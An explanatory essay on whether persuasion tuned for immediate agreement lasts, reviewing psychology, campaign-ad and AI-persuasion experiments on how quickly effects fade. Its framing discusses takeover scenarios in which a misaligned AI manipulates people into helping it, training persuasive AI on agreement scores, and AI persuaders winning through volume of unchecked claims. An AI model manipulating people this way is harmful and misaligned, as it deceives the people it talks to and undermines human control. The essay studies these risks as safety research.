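# Does persuasion optimized for immediate agreement change what people believe and do for long?

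## What is the difference between winning agreement and changing a mind?

Persuasion is a kind of influence in which one party tries to change what another believes or does by appealing to that person's own thinking, in a way the person could in principle resist. This roughly follows the definition in Jones and Bergen (2024). Their paper, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reserves "manipulation" for covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Researchers often measure persuasion by asking people what they think as soon as the message ends, and developers can train conversational AI on the same kind of answer. Whether a system trained this way would change people's beliefs and behavior for long matters to AI safety because, in some accounts of how a misaligned AI system could gain decisive power (takeover scenarios), the system persuades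 people to help it.

Suppose a woman chats with an AI system for ten minutes about a tram line that her city may build. Before the chat, she rates the statement "the city should build the line" at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterward, she rates it 54 and says she will sign a petition in favor. A month later, researchers could check what she says, what she believes, and whether she signed. They could ask her the same question again and look for her name on the petition. Her belief is harder to check because nobody can observe it directly, but they could try to find out whether she gives the same answer to a friend who hates the plan and whether she counts on the tram when she looks for a flat.

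The answers can differ. She may still say 54 but never have signed. Or she may have signed on the spot because the link was in front of her, but hold the same view today as before the chat.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that the tram would halve her trip to work. An attitude is her evaluation of something, which researchers usually measure as agreement with a statement on a scale, like the 54. An intention is a plan to act ("I will sign"), and behavior is what she then does. Compliance is doing or saying what someone else asks, with or without a change of view. A durable change is a change in belief, attitude or behavior that researchers can still measure weeks or months after the influence ends.

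### Kelman's three processes

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes his doctoral research, published in 1953, in which seventh-grade students heard a talk about comic books that went against their own opinions and then wrote essays giving their views. He pressed one group hard to side with the speaker, using the instructions and an attractive, guaranteed reward, and left another group much freer. The pressed students sided with the speaker more often, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group changed its attitudes more. This held even for students in the freer group who had written against the speaker. Choosing the method that produced more agreement in the essays would therefore have meant choosing the one that changed attitudes less. A single study of schoolchildren and comic books is limited evidence on its own, but it shows that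 the two outcomes can move in opposite directions.

Kelman at first described this as a split between public conformity and private acceptance. Religious conversion and the "thought reform" of prisoners in Communist China made him doubt that two categories were enough. Those converts seemed to believe what they said, but their belief depended heavily on outside support. Kelman (1958) therefore distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*.

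In compliance, a person goes along in order to get something from the influencer, such as a reward, an escape from punishment or plain approval. The new opinion appears only where the influencer might notice it. (This is narrower than the everyday sense above, because it includes the motive.)

In identification, a person adopts an opinion because it belongs to a relationship that forms part of their self-image, such as a friendship or membership in a party. They privately believe the opinion, but they express it only when that relationship is on their mind, and it stays separate from their other values.

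A person internalizes an opinion when its content fits values they already have. They then tend to express it whenever those values are at stake, whether or not anyone is watching, and it shifts along with their other beliefs. Internalization doesn't have to be rational. In a 1961 article reprinted in *Foundations of Communications Theory* (Sereno and Mortensen, 1970), Kelman gives the example of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they suit a paranoid view of the world. He also warns that the three processes seldom occur in pure form.

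The woman in the tram case could have reached the same 54 by any of these routes. She may have wanted to be agreeable to a polite conversation partner. She may have used this assistant for a year and like to think they see things alike. Or the chat may have brought out that the line would stop at the hospital where her mother gets treatment, which she cares about a great deal and had not connected with trams.

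To test his scheme, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The interviewees differed in the source of their power. One controlled things the students might need, one was someone they might want to be associated with, one was credible, and the fourth, for comparison, was low on all three qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires. For the first, the speaker was fresh in their minds and could see their answers. For the second, the speaker was still fresh in their minds but could not see their answers. For the third, the speaker was no longer fresh in their minds and could not see their answers.

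The results matched the scheme. The change produced by the speaker who controlled rewards depended on surveillance, and the change produced by the attractive speaker depended on the students having that speaker in mind. The change produced by the credible speaker depended on neither. A researcher who had used only the first questionnaire would have concluded that all three speakers had succeeded. The tram chat ends with nearly the same test as that questionnaire, since the AI system is still on the screen and has just asked her what she thinks.

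Kelman's distinctions concern the circumstances in which people express an opinion, and only indirectly how long it lasts. An official who voices approved opinions to keep a government job can go on complying for decades if someone keeps checking. Someone who has internalized an opinion can still drop it next week after hearing a better argument. So how long people keep voicing a new opinion doesn't by itself show whether they changed their minds.

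### How experiments measure an effect and its retention

The woman's rating rose by 14 points, but the chat may not have caused the whole increase. She might have read about the tram in the newspaper that morning, or chosen a higher number because someone asked her twice. Nobody can observe what the same person would have said without the chat. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to a treated group, which gets the message, or a control group, which does not, and compare the groups' averages.

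Sereno and Mortensen's collection also describes an early use of a control group, in the US War Department's research during the Second World War. Carl Hovland and two colleagues gave two groups of 214 soldiers a talk arguing that the war with Japan would continue long after Germany's surrender. Another 197 soldiers heard no talk but answered the same questions before and after. The researchers compared the average change in each group that heard a talk with the change among the 197.

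The difference between treated and control groups right after the message is the immediate effect. Suppose a tram experiment gave these averages:

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 54 | 47 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Difference | 0 | 12 | 4 |

The immediate effect is 12 points, and 4 points remain a month later. Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people, here 4/12, or about 33%. Without the control group, researchers would have seen a 14-point rise shrink to 7 points and calculated retention as 50%.

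The words "in the same people" matter because many participants never answer the follow-up. If the immediate effect among those who did answer was only 8 points, the 4 points that remain are half of it, not a third. Retention is also imprecise when the immediate effect is small. If the immediate effect is 2 points and the effect at follow-up is 1 point, give or take 1.5, retention could be anything from below zero to above 100%. For behavior, researchers usually compare rates. If 9% of the treated group and 6% of the control group sign the petition, the effect is 3 percentage points.

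Researchers have long measured a message's effects more than once. Hovland and Weiss (1951) designed an experiment to compare what people took in and what they retained from identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. A 1953 experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis, in Sereno and Mortensen's collection, shows that a test done before people hear counterarguments can miss a difference between messages. People heard a message arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. One version gave only the arguments for this claim, and the other included opposing arguments. A week later, half of each group heard counterarguments. The two versions had worked equally well among people who heard no counterarguments, but the two-sided version held up better among those who did.

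### The argument from prediction and search

An AI system might be much better at this than a good salesman. A human persuader thinks of a few things to say, guesses how the listener will take each, and says the most promising. An AI system could generate thousands of candidate messages, use a model of this particular listener to predict the response to each, and send only the one with the highest predicted response. A better model would make fewer wrong predictions, and a larger pool of messages would be more likely to contain something very effective. Each reply from the listener would also give the model new data.

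Jones and Bergen review evidence that AI could be trained to persuade people. By 2024, language models had partial and growing success on tests of theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people think and want. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards outputs for scoring well, has produced programs that play Go better than the researchers who trained them. It might likewise find arguments that persuade people for reasons no human operator understands. Clicks, user sentiment and agreement in conversation also provide quick and plentiful feedback. But the review also notes that AI might add little to the best human messages, since advertisers and campaigners have spent careers refining persuasion, or that messages on opposite sides might cancel out.

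According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher counts social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could be especially important to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. The AI could use it to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. The AI would not have to start with this skill, because a system that was strong enough at AI research might build its own social skills. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, with no such gain in power.

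Davis's doubt applies to intelligence in general. The case for persuasion has a more specific gap, because "response" can mean different things. Prediction and search produce more of whatever response the model predicts. If the model predicts the number that people give at the end of a chat, there is good reason to expect AI systems to become very good at raising that number. Getting an engineer to keep a secret from colleagues for a year is a very different kind of response, and it takes a further argument to show that systems good at producing the first would also be good at producing the second.

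### Barnes's objection and Goodhart's law

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argues that persuasive AI is worth worrying about. She thinks training data would be easy to buy, since at $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which people report their opinions. But one of her reasons for doubt is that such a report is "not an ideal reward signal", because it is short-term and what people say they believe may differ from what they do believe. She also separates beliefs that strongly inform a person's actions from beliefs that people profess for social reasons, often to show which group they belong to. She thinks the professed beliefs are probably easier to change and less consequential. They still matter somewhat, because the more people profess a belief for show, the more likely it is that someone takes it seriously and acts on it.

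She answered the objection in the same passage by saying that a developer can run follow-up surveys or track how people use a product over a longer period, and that this gets easier once people talk with AI personas regularly. A persuader could also return before the effect wears off. She thought that rewarding a system for the opinions a person holds several days later would still be a much easier training problem than teaching it to act in the world over days to years.

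This reply answers the complaint about time better than the complaint about sincerity. A person who wanted to please in the first survey may want to please again a month later. Records of what people do are better evidence, at least for the behavior that a product happens to record. Paying participants for another five minutes a month later would also reduce the number of conversations that Barnes's $100 million could buy from 30 million to 20 million, and the developer would wait a month for each result. A rich developer could accept that, but it's less clear that one would bother when immediate answers are available. Barnes's own benchmark for "highly competent persuasion" was an even chance that a person comes to trust the AI above other sources, at the time and for only the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range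 strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up".

Agreement at the end of a chat is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that someone optimizes in place of the one they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimizes it. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* includes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe the failure as using a metric so hard that further optimization is ineffective or does harm.

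In ordinary conversation, people who say they agree with a claim are presumably more likely than others to act on it, so asking whether they agree is a sensible measure of persuasion. But a system that searches for messages that win agreement changes the mix of messages people hear. A score based on agreement doesn't distinguish messages that give listeners a good reason from those that flatter them or make it awkward to keep disagreeing, and some high-scoring messages will be of each kind.

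Goodhart's law is only a rule of thumb, though, and doesn't predict the size of the effect. Under this kind of pressure, immediate agreement might lose a little of its link to lasting change or nearly all of it, and only evidence about people can settle which. We need to know how much of an ordinary persuasive effect remains after some weeks, for both human and AI persuaders, and how often people act on agreement they have voiced. We also need to know how both change when someone picks messages for their immediate score. The answer may also depend on the persuader's goal, since getting one signature for a takeover plan this afternoon is far easier than keeping helpers loyal to it for a year.

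## How quickly do changes made by human persuasion fade?

Some of the best measurements of how quickly persuasion fades come from election campaigns, where many people hear the same message and pollsters are already calling them. In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize when its advertisements started in 18 media markets and how much television airtime each market got. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tested about $2 million of television and radio advertising and polled voters by telephone (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011).

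According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in the weeks when the television ads ran. The effect on the following week's opinion was close to zero, at −0.17 points. The radio ads had no significant effect. J-PAL puts the cost of television at under $5 per persuaded voter, but the effect had faded a week or two later.

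The Texas figures are weekly, so they don't show how fast the effect faded. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured how the effect of ads faded day by day in the 2000 US presidential election. They used about 12,000 telephone interviews, with a fresh sample of people each day from September 1 to Election Day, and matched each person to the ads that had run in their area over the previous 42 days. They estimated that the effect had a half-life (the time it takes to fall by half) of about four days, with between 5% and 10% remaining after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days, and they detected no long-run effect.

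Nobody randomized these ads, so the estimates depend on statistical controls for local politics, campaign news and door-knocking. As a check, Hill and colleagues looked for an effect of the ads among people who watched no television news and found none. This is weak reassurance, because the 864 people in that group were too few to rule out an effect of the usual size.

The ads with the largest immediate effect also faded fastest. In the 2006 races, a candidate who ran twice as many ads as the opponent gained about 2.5 points that day, compared with half a point in the presidential race. Hill and colleagues suggest that people form opinions in two ways. Some update their opinion as each message arrives, so the opinion can outlast their memory of the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. If voters care less about House races, more of them will be in the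 second group, and yesterday's ad will sway them a lot until they forget it.

### What is left of early persuasion by election day

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine of their own. When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect in the existing experiments was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Earlier contact had an average effect of 2.13 points when researchers measured it immediately, although the 95% confidence interval just included zero. When they measured it later, the average was −0.59 points.

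Only two of the existing experiments took both measurements for the same messages. One was Perry's television campaign, and the other tested campaign mail, whose effect fell from about 3 points to slightly below zero. The evidence that early persuasion disappears by election day is therefore much weaker than the total of 49 field experiments suggests. The interval around the later average also runs from −2.5 to 1.4 points, so a small effect could remain.

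Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn (2017) report a partial counterexample from the same state in *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*. They ran a very large field experiment in the 2014 race for Texas governor and found some durable effects on attitudes toward the sponsoring candidate when the campaign combined several kinds of outreach.

### Arguments often outlast advertisements

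More of the effect of persuasion remains in survey experiments on policy questions than after campaign ads. Persuading people is harder in a campaign, where they may already have firm views on the candidate and an opponent is telling them the opposite.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 experiments in which people read or watched something, then answered the same questions immediately and about ten days later. Fifteen used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and three used a nationally representative US panel. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained at the follow-up.

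Before looking at retention, Coppock sorted the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last. He thinks of an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A frame makes people put more weight on a consideration they already have, as when a question about gun control mentions public safety. Information adds a new consideration, such as research on whether the death penalty deters crime. He predicted that new considerations would stay in people's minds, while the weights would return to their earlier levels. Retention was 18% where he expected weak persistence, 34% where he expected moderate persistence and 58% where he expected strong persistence, a group made up of the experiments that mainly gave information.

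The weak group's average of 18% in that ranking depends heavily on one experiment. It told people what economists agree on, and 15% of its effect remained. Coppock's averages give precise experiments more weight, and by his published standard errors, this one has about 85% of the weight in its group. He put it there because it more or less tells people the right answer, but he acknowledges that it also gives them information. Without it, average retention in the weak group would be about 37%, no worse than in the moderate group. If it were moved to the strong group, that group's average would fall from 58% to about 46%. Information probably does outlast framing, but the gap may be much smaller than 18% versus 58%.

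He also found essentially no relation between the size of an effect and its retention, whereas in the advertising data larger effects faded faster.

One of the 18 experiments, which Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) describe in full in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, had a second follow-up after 30 days. They enrolled 3,567 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each either nothing or one of five real newspaper opinion pieces, on subjects such as Amtrak, veterans and a flat tax. Readers moved about half a point on a seven-point scale toward the author's position, and Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. About 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30.

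The effect of a cue from a political leader can partly last for days, even though a cue contains much less argument than an op-ed. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed Americans the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama on issues such as foreign aid and a sales tax on online purchases. People moved about half a point on a seven-point scale toward their own side's leader. Three days later, around half of this effect remained among the 773 people who finished both surveys. Coppock had earlier found −3% retention ten days after party endorsements, but the standard error was 48 percentage points, so his result hardly conflicts with theirs.

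The effects of other kinds of messages last for periods within this range. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video clip from partisan media can last up to a week. In a meta-analysis of 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, Holliday and colleagues found that the average treatment shifted hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and that the effect faded within two weeks (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Why depolarization is hard*).

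### People who leave before the follow-up

All estimates of how much persuasion lasts that come from repeated surveys depend on who answers the later ones. In the op-ed experiment, 84% of participants answered after ten days and 69% after thirty. Dropout usually isn't random, so it can bias these estimates as well as make them less precise. In *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), dropout depended on whether people had enjoyed the previous survey, whether they took it by phone or online, and on personality, including open-mindedness. Open-minded people may also be easier to persuade.

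Dropout could make the tram experiment show a lasting effect when there is none. Suppose that a month after the chat, the treated and control groups would both average 43 if everyone answered the follow-up, so the true effect is zero. Of the 100 people in the treated group, 20 disliked being lectured about trams and don't answer. They would have averaged 23. The other 80 average 48, so the researchers compare 48 with the control group's 43 and report an effect of 5 points.

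The definition of retention requires calculating the immediate effect among the same 80 people, which makes the comparison fair if the same kinds of people leave both groups. Here, the chat drove away the people who disliked it, so both measurements are too high, and using the same 80 people doesn't correct that. Coppock's analysis assumes that nobody's decision to return depends on which message they saw. Researchers can partly test this assumption by comparing dropout rates between groups, and Coppock and colleagues found no significant difference in theirs. But the rates can be equal even when different kinds of people leave each group. For instance, the chat might put off opponents of the tram while an equal number of supporters leave the control group out of boredom.

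Tappin and Hewitt did find uneven dropout on foreign aid. Of the 92 people who dropped out after the messages, 63 were in the group that saw no cue and 29 were in the group that saw one. They reran the analysis without foreign aid and got substantively the same result. Losing about 9% of people between the surveys left little room for bias anyway, but losing 31% leaves far more.

Polling a new sample each day, as in the 2000 election data, avoids this problem because nobody has to be surveyed twice. But researchers can't track individuals this way, so they have to infer fading by comparing different people.

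### Why one half-life does not fit

An effect with a constant half-life loses the same fraction of what is left in every equal stretch of time. With a four-day half-life, about 18% of the effect would remain after ten days (0.5^(10/4)) and 0.07% after six weeks (0.5^(42/4)). Coppock found nearly half remaining at ten days, and Hill and colleagues found 5–10% remaining at six weeks, roughly a hundred times what their own four-day half-life would imply.

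Part of the gap between 18% and 44% comes from the difference in messages, since there is no reason to expect an op-ed and a campaign ad to fade at the same rate. But no single half-life fits the op-ed results. With a constant half-life, an effect that falls to 52% of its initial size in ten days should fall to 14% (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52) in thirty. The measured figure was 50%, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

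Two parts that fade at different speeds do much better. If a share p of the effect halves every a days and the rest halves every b days, the share remaining after t days is

p × 2^(−t/a) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/b)

The table compares two such mixtures with the measurements. The shares and half-lives are only illustrations, chosen to come close to the data.

| | Day 4 | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
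| One part, halving every 4 days | 50% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% halving every 3.5 days, 10% every 60 days | 50% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| Presidential ads, Hill and colleagues | about 50% | | | 5–10% |
| 50% halving every 2 days, 50% not fading | 63% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Op-eds, Coppock and colleagues | | 52% | 50% | |

The first mixture has an overall half-life of four days and still leaves a small effect at six weeks. The second matches the op-eds' effects at both follow-ups. On this reading, ads and op-eds differ mostly in how much of the immediate effect fades slowly, perhaps a tenth for presidential ads and half for op-eds.

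The evidence that effects drop steeply and then flatten is strong for the op-eds and weaker for the ads. When Hill and colleagues fitted a single exponential to the presidential data, they got a half-life of 11 days, because the curve had to stay high enough to match the effects that remained at five and six weeks. A curve that drops steeply and then flattens gave 2 days. The flattening curves fitted only slightly better, and in the 2006 races the plain exponential fitted slightly better than they did. The estimate of "about four days" is therefore rough, because it depends heavily on the choice of curve.

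The op-ed results also don't show how quickly the short-lived part of the effect fades. Nobody surveyed the readers between the first survey and day ten, so half the effect could have faded over a week or disappeared right after the first survey. The average also can't show whether every reader lost half of the change or half the readers lost all of it. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman that suggests people differ somewhat in this. Arguments about urban growth had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among the few participants who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

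A developer who measures agreement at the end of a chat sees the combined effect of the part that fades quickly and the part that fades slowly. A message with an immediate effect of 12 points, of which 10% fades slowly, would score higher on that measure than a message with an effect of 6 points, of which 50% fades slowly. A month later, the first message would have an effect of about 1 point and the second about 3.

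### When persuasion grows with time

Some messages become more persuasive over time. In the Second World War, Hovland and his colleagues showed soldiers an army propaganda film and found that viewers' opinions differed more from non-viewers' after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect. They first proposed that people discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the arguments. But when Hovland and Weiss tested memory, people could still name the untrustworthy source weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had come to connect the source with the message less readily.

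Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets, most of them from American university students. They measured change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Among people who heard a message from a credible source, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations between the first measurement and the second. Among people who had a reason to discount the message, agreement rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who received no message. The rise therefore doesn't show a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. On average, the effect of a discounted message stayed about the same, while the effect of a message from a credible source faded.

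Agreement does grow under particular conditions. People have to receive the reason for doubt after they have taken in the message's arguments. They also need the ability and motivation to think about those arguments, for instance because the topic affects them or they hear the message twice. In those conditions, agreement rose by 0.25. It also rose most where the reason for doubt had almost cancelled the message's initial effect. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the group given a reason for doubt, so most of these experiments couldn't have detected a small effect on their own. In Coppock's 18 experiments, no message that failed at first later succeeded, although he grants that his messages probably didn't meet the conditions.

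A real sleeper effect starts with a message that appears to have failed, so someone who picks messages by their immediate score would discard it.

### Why effects fade

An effect could fade because people who had changed their minds forgot the message, later heard the other side, or drifted back to the views of their party. It could also fade because people had only been polite to the researcher and never changed their minds.

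Researchers can test whether people are only agreeing out of politeness by having someone with no visible connection to the message question them the same day. If the effect is already gone, the message never changed their attitudes. Kelman did something like this when he gave his students questionnaires that the speaker could not see. Secret ballots allow a similar test on a larger scale. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with county vote totals in 2000 and found that ads from the day before the election had about 28 times the effect per viewing of ads from the preceding weeks. Voters in a booth have no researcher to please, so at least for ads, much of the fast-fading effect seems to be a real change that doesn't last. Such a change can still matter a great deal if people make their decision before it fades.

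People might appear to stay persuaded only because they remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. To test this, Tappin and Hewitt asked only a random half of their participants for their opinions in the first survey. Three days later, the cues had influenced the other half at least as much.

If changes fade because people forget, they should fade as memory does, and reminders should slow the fading. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested this with messages that warn people about misinformation before they meet it. In one experiment, participants saw a misleading petition about climate science immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after the warning, and some repeated the warning on day 10. Across the experiments, boosters aimed at memory made resistance last longer, which supports forgetting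 as a cause, at least for warnings. Persuasion can be different, because people who update their opinion as they read can forget every argument and keep the opinion. In the 1990s, Milton Lodge and colleagues found that people judged fictitious candidates by all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall.

Counter-messages should speed up fading where opponents are active. Researchers can test this by giving a random half of the audience the opposing case, as Lumsdaine and Janis did with their talk on Soviet atomic bombs. Comparisons between elections are less clear. The 2000 presidential race had at least five times as much advertising as the busiest 2006 races, yet the effects of its ads faded more slowly. If opposing messages were the main cause of fading, the effects should have faded faster in 2000, but voters also care more about presidential races, which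 may have slowed the fading.

The measured effect can also shrink because the control group catches up. People who never got the campaign's letter might read the same facts in the newspaper a week later, while the people who did get it may not have changed their minds back. Kalla and Broockman give a partly similar account of general elections, in which the media have already told voters nearly everything a campaign could by election day. Researchers could tell whether the control group caught up by checking whether the treated group's ratings fall or the control group's rise.

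The other part of Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters return to their party. Close to a general election, voters know which party each candidate belongs to, and this outweighs what a canvasser told them months earlier. In votes on ballot measures, which have no party labels, campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 points. Many of those contests were hard-fought, so competition alone can't explain why contact fails in general elections. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes a similar pattern, in which warnings on fake news stories helped briefly before partisan bias returned.

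If persuasion fades because people return to party loyalty, messages against a person's party should fade faster than messages that agree with it. Two results fit poorly with this as a general explanation. Tappin and Hewitt's cues pushed people toward their own party's leader, yet half the effect disappeared in three days. The op-eds moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, and half the effect remained a month later.

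To separate these causes in the tram case, researchers would need to split participants at random several times within one experiment. An unrelated polling firm could question some participants that same evening. If the effect had already gone, people were being polite. A week later, a random half could get a short reminder of the arguments. If the reminder brought the effect back, they had forgotten the arguments. A separately chosen random half could get a leaflet from the tram's opponents. If only the people who read it lost the effect, the opponents had won them over. If the people who returned to their old view were mostly those whose party opposes the tram, party loyalty is the likelier cause.

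## Do changes made by conversational AI last longer?

A month after talking with an AI system, people keep much more of the resulting change than they do after seeing a campaign ad, and perhaps slightly less than after reading an op-ed. By ten months, most of it is gone. But an AI chat about a policy and an ad for a governor differ in persuader, message and topic, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the persuader. The cleanest test is to have AI systems and people persuade the same pool of listeners on the same issues.

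### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments of this kind between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and then rated the stance again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

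The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and offered top performers up to £1,000.

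After the AI beat the debaters, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

| Persuaders | Number | Immediate effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
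| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The improvement after coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with people.

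Most of AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted the immediate effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

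AI's effects might fade faster because a person who gets 300 words at once has little time to think of objections, and attitudes that people form without much scrutiny tend to be less stable.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. From the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people (about 69% of the original participants) rated their issues again. The typical delay was ten months, and the shortest delays were about five months.

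Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9). AI still led by 1.5 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Retention was 14% for AI and 5% for people, but the data are too imprecise to show that changes made by AI last longer. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, about 1 point would have remained, which is well inside their interval. AI started with a much larger effect, so what remained of it was easier to detect. The experiment does show that AI's remaining effect was larger, and it gives no sign that AI's effect faded faster, as we would expect if the worry about scrutiny were right.

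Dropout is less likely to bias the results here than in most follow-ups. Participants had about four conversations each on average and were randomly assigned an AI or human partner each time. When someone who had talked with both didn't return, the researchers lost conversations from both conditions. Return rates didn't differ between the AI and human conditions, and AI's lead remained when the researchers checked for uneven dropout. They didn't preregister the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the models they had preregistered for the main experiments.

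Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or by people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies much less to the 11 points that disappeared. Those could have been real changes that wore off, or people agreeing out of politeness at the time.

### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Its 2,888 participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral subject, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve because, in earlier experiments with petitions and donations, conversations dense with general information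 had done less to make people act.

AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the same choice about donating it. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it remained.

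The result shows that one good conversation didn't make people noticeably more generous donors. Their opinion of the charity may not have gone back to where it started, though, because some who gave the first time may have felt they had done their share. Save the Children also kept the first donation, and a one-time action like that is enough for some persuaders.

### One month later

Several of the same researchers had already run a one-month follow-up in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. That study had 19 language models argue for political positions in three experiments with 76,977 UK participants. In the first experiment, the researchers questioned people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. On one set of ten issues, the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, so 36% of it remained. On a much broader set, it fell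 from 9.0 to 3.8, so 42% remained. These participants had talked with GPT-4o as its developer released it, and the researchers only later built versions that selected replies for their predicted effect.

Some participants in that experiment read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of having a conversation. The message moved them 6.1 points at first and 3.0 points a month later, so about half of the effect remained. The conversation had a clearly larger effect than the message at first, but a month later their effects were nearly equal.

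| | Right after | One month later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% |
| Written message by GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% |

In a direct comparison, conversation's immediate lead of 2.9 points over one-way messages shrank by 2.8 points after a month. The 95% interval for the shrinkage runs from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but a lead of a point or two could have survived. Hackenburg and colleagues present the immediate lead as evidence that conversation could replace one-way messages in political persuasion. But a campaign that chose conversation for its higher immediate score might gain almost nothing that lasted a month.

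The evidence on elections is weaker. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a bot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants whose bot supported the candidate they opposed moved toward that candidate by about two to four points out of 100. More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered follow-up questions.

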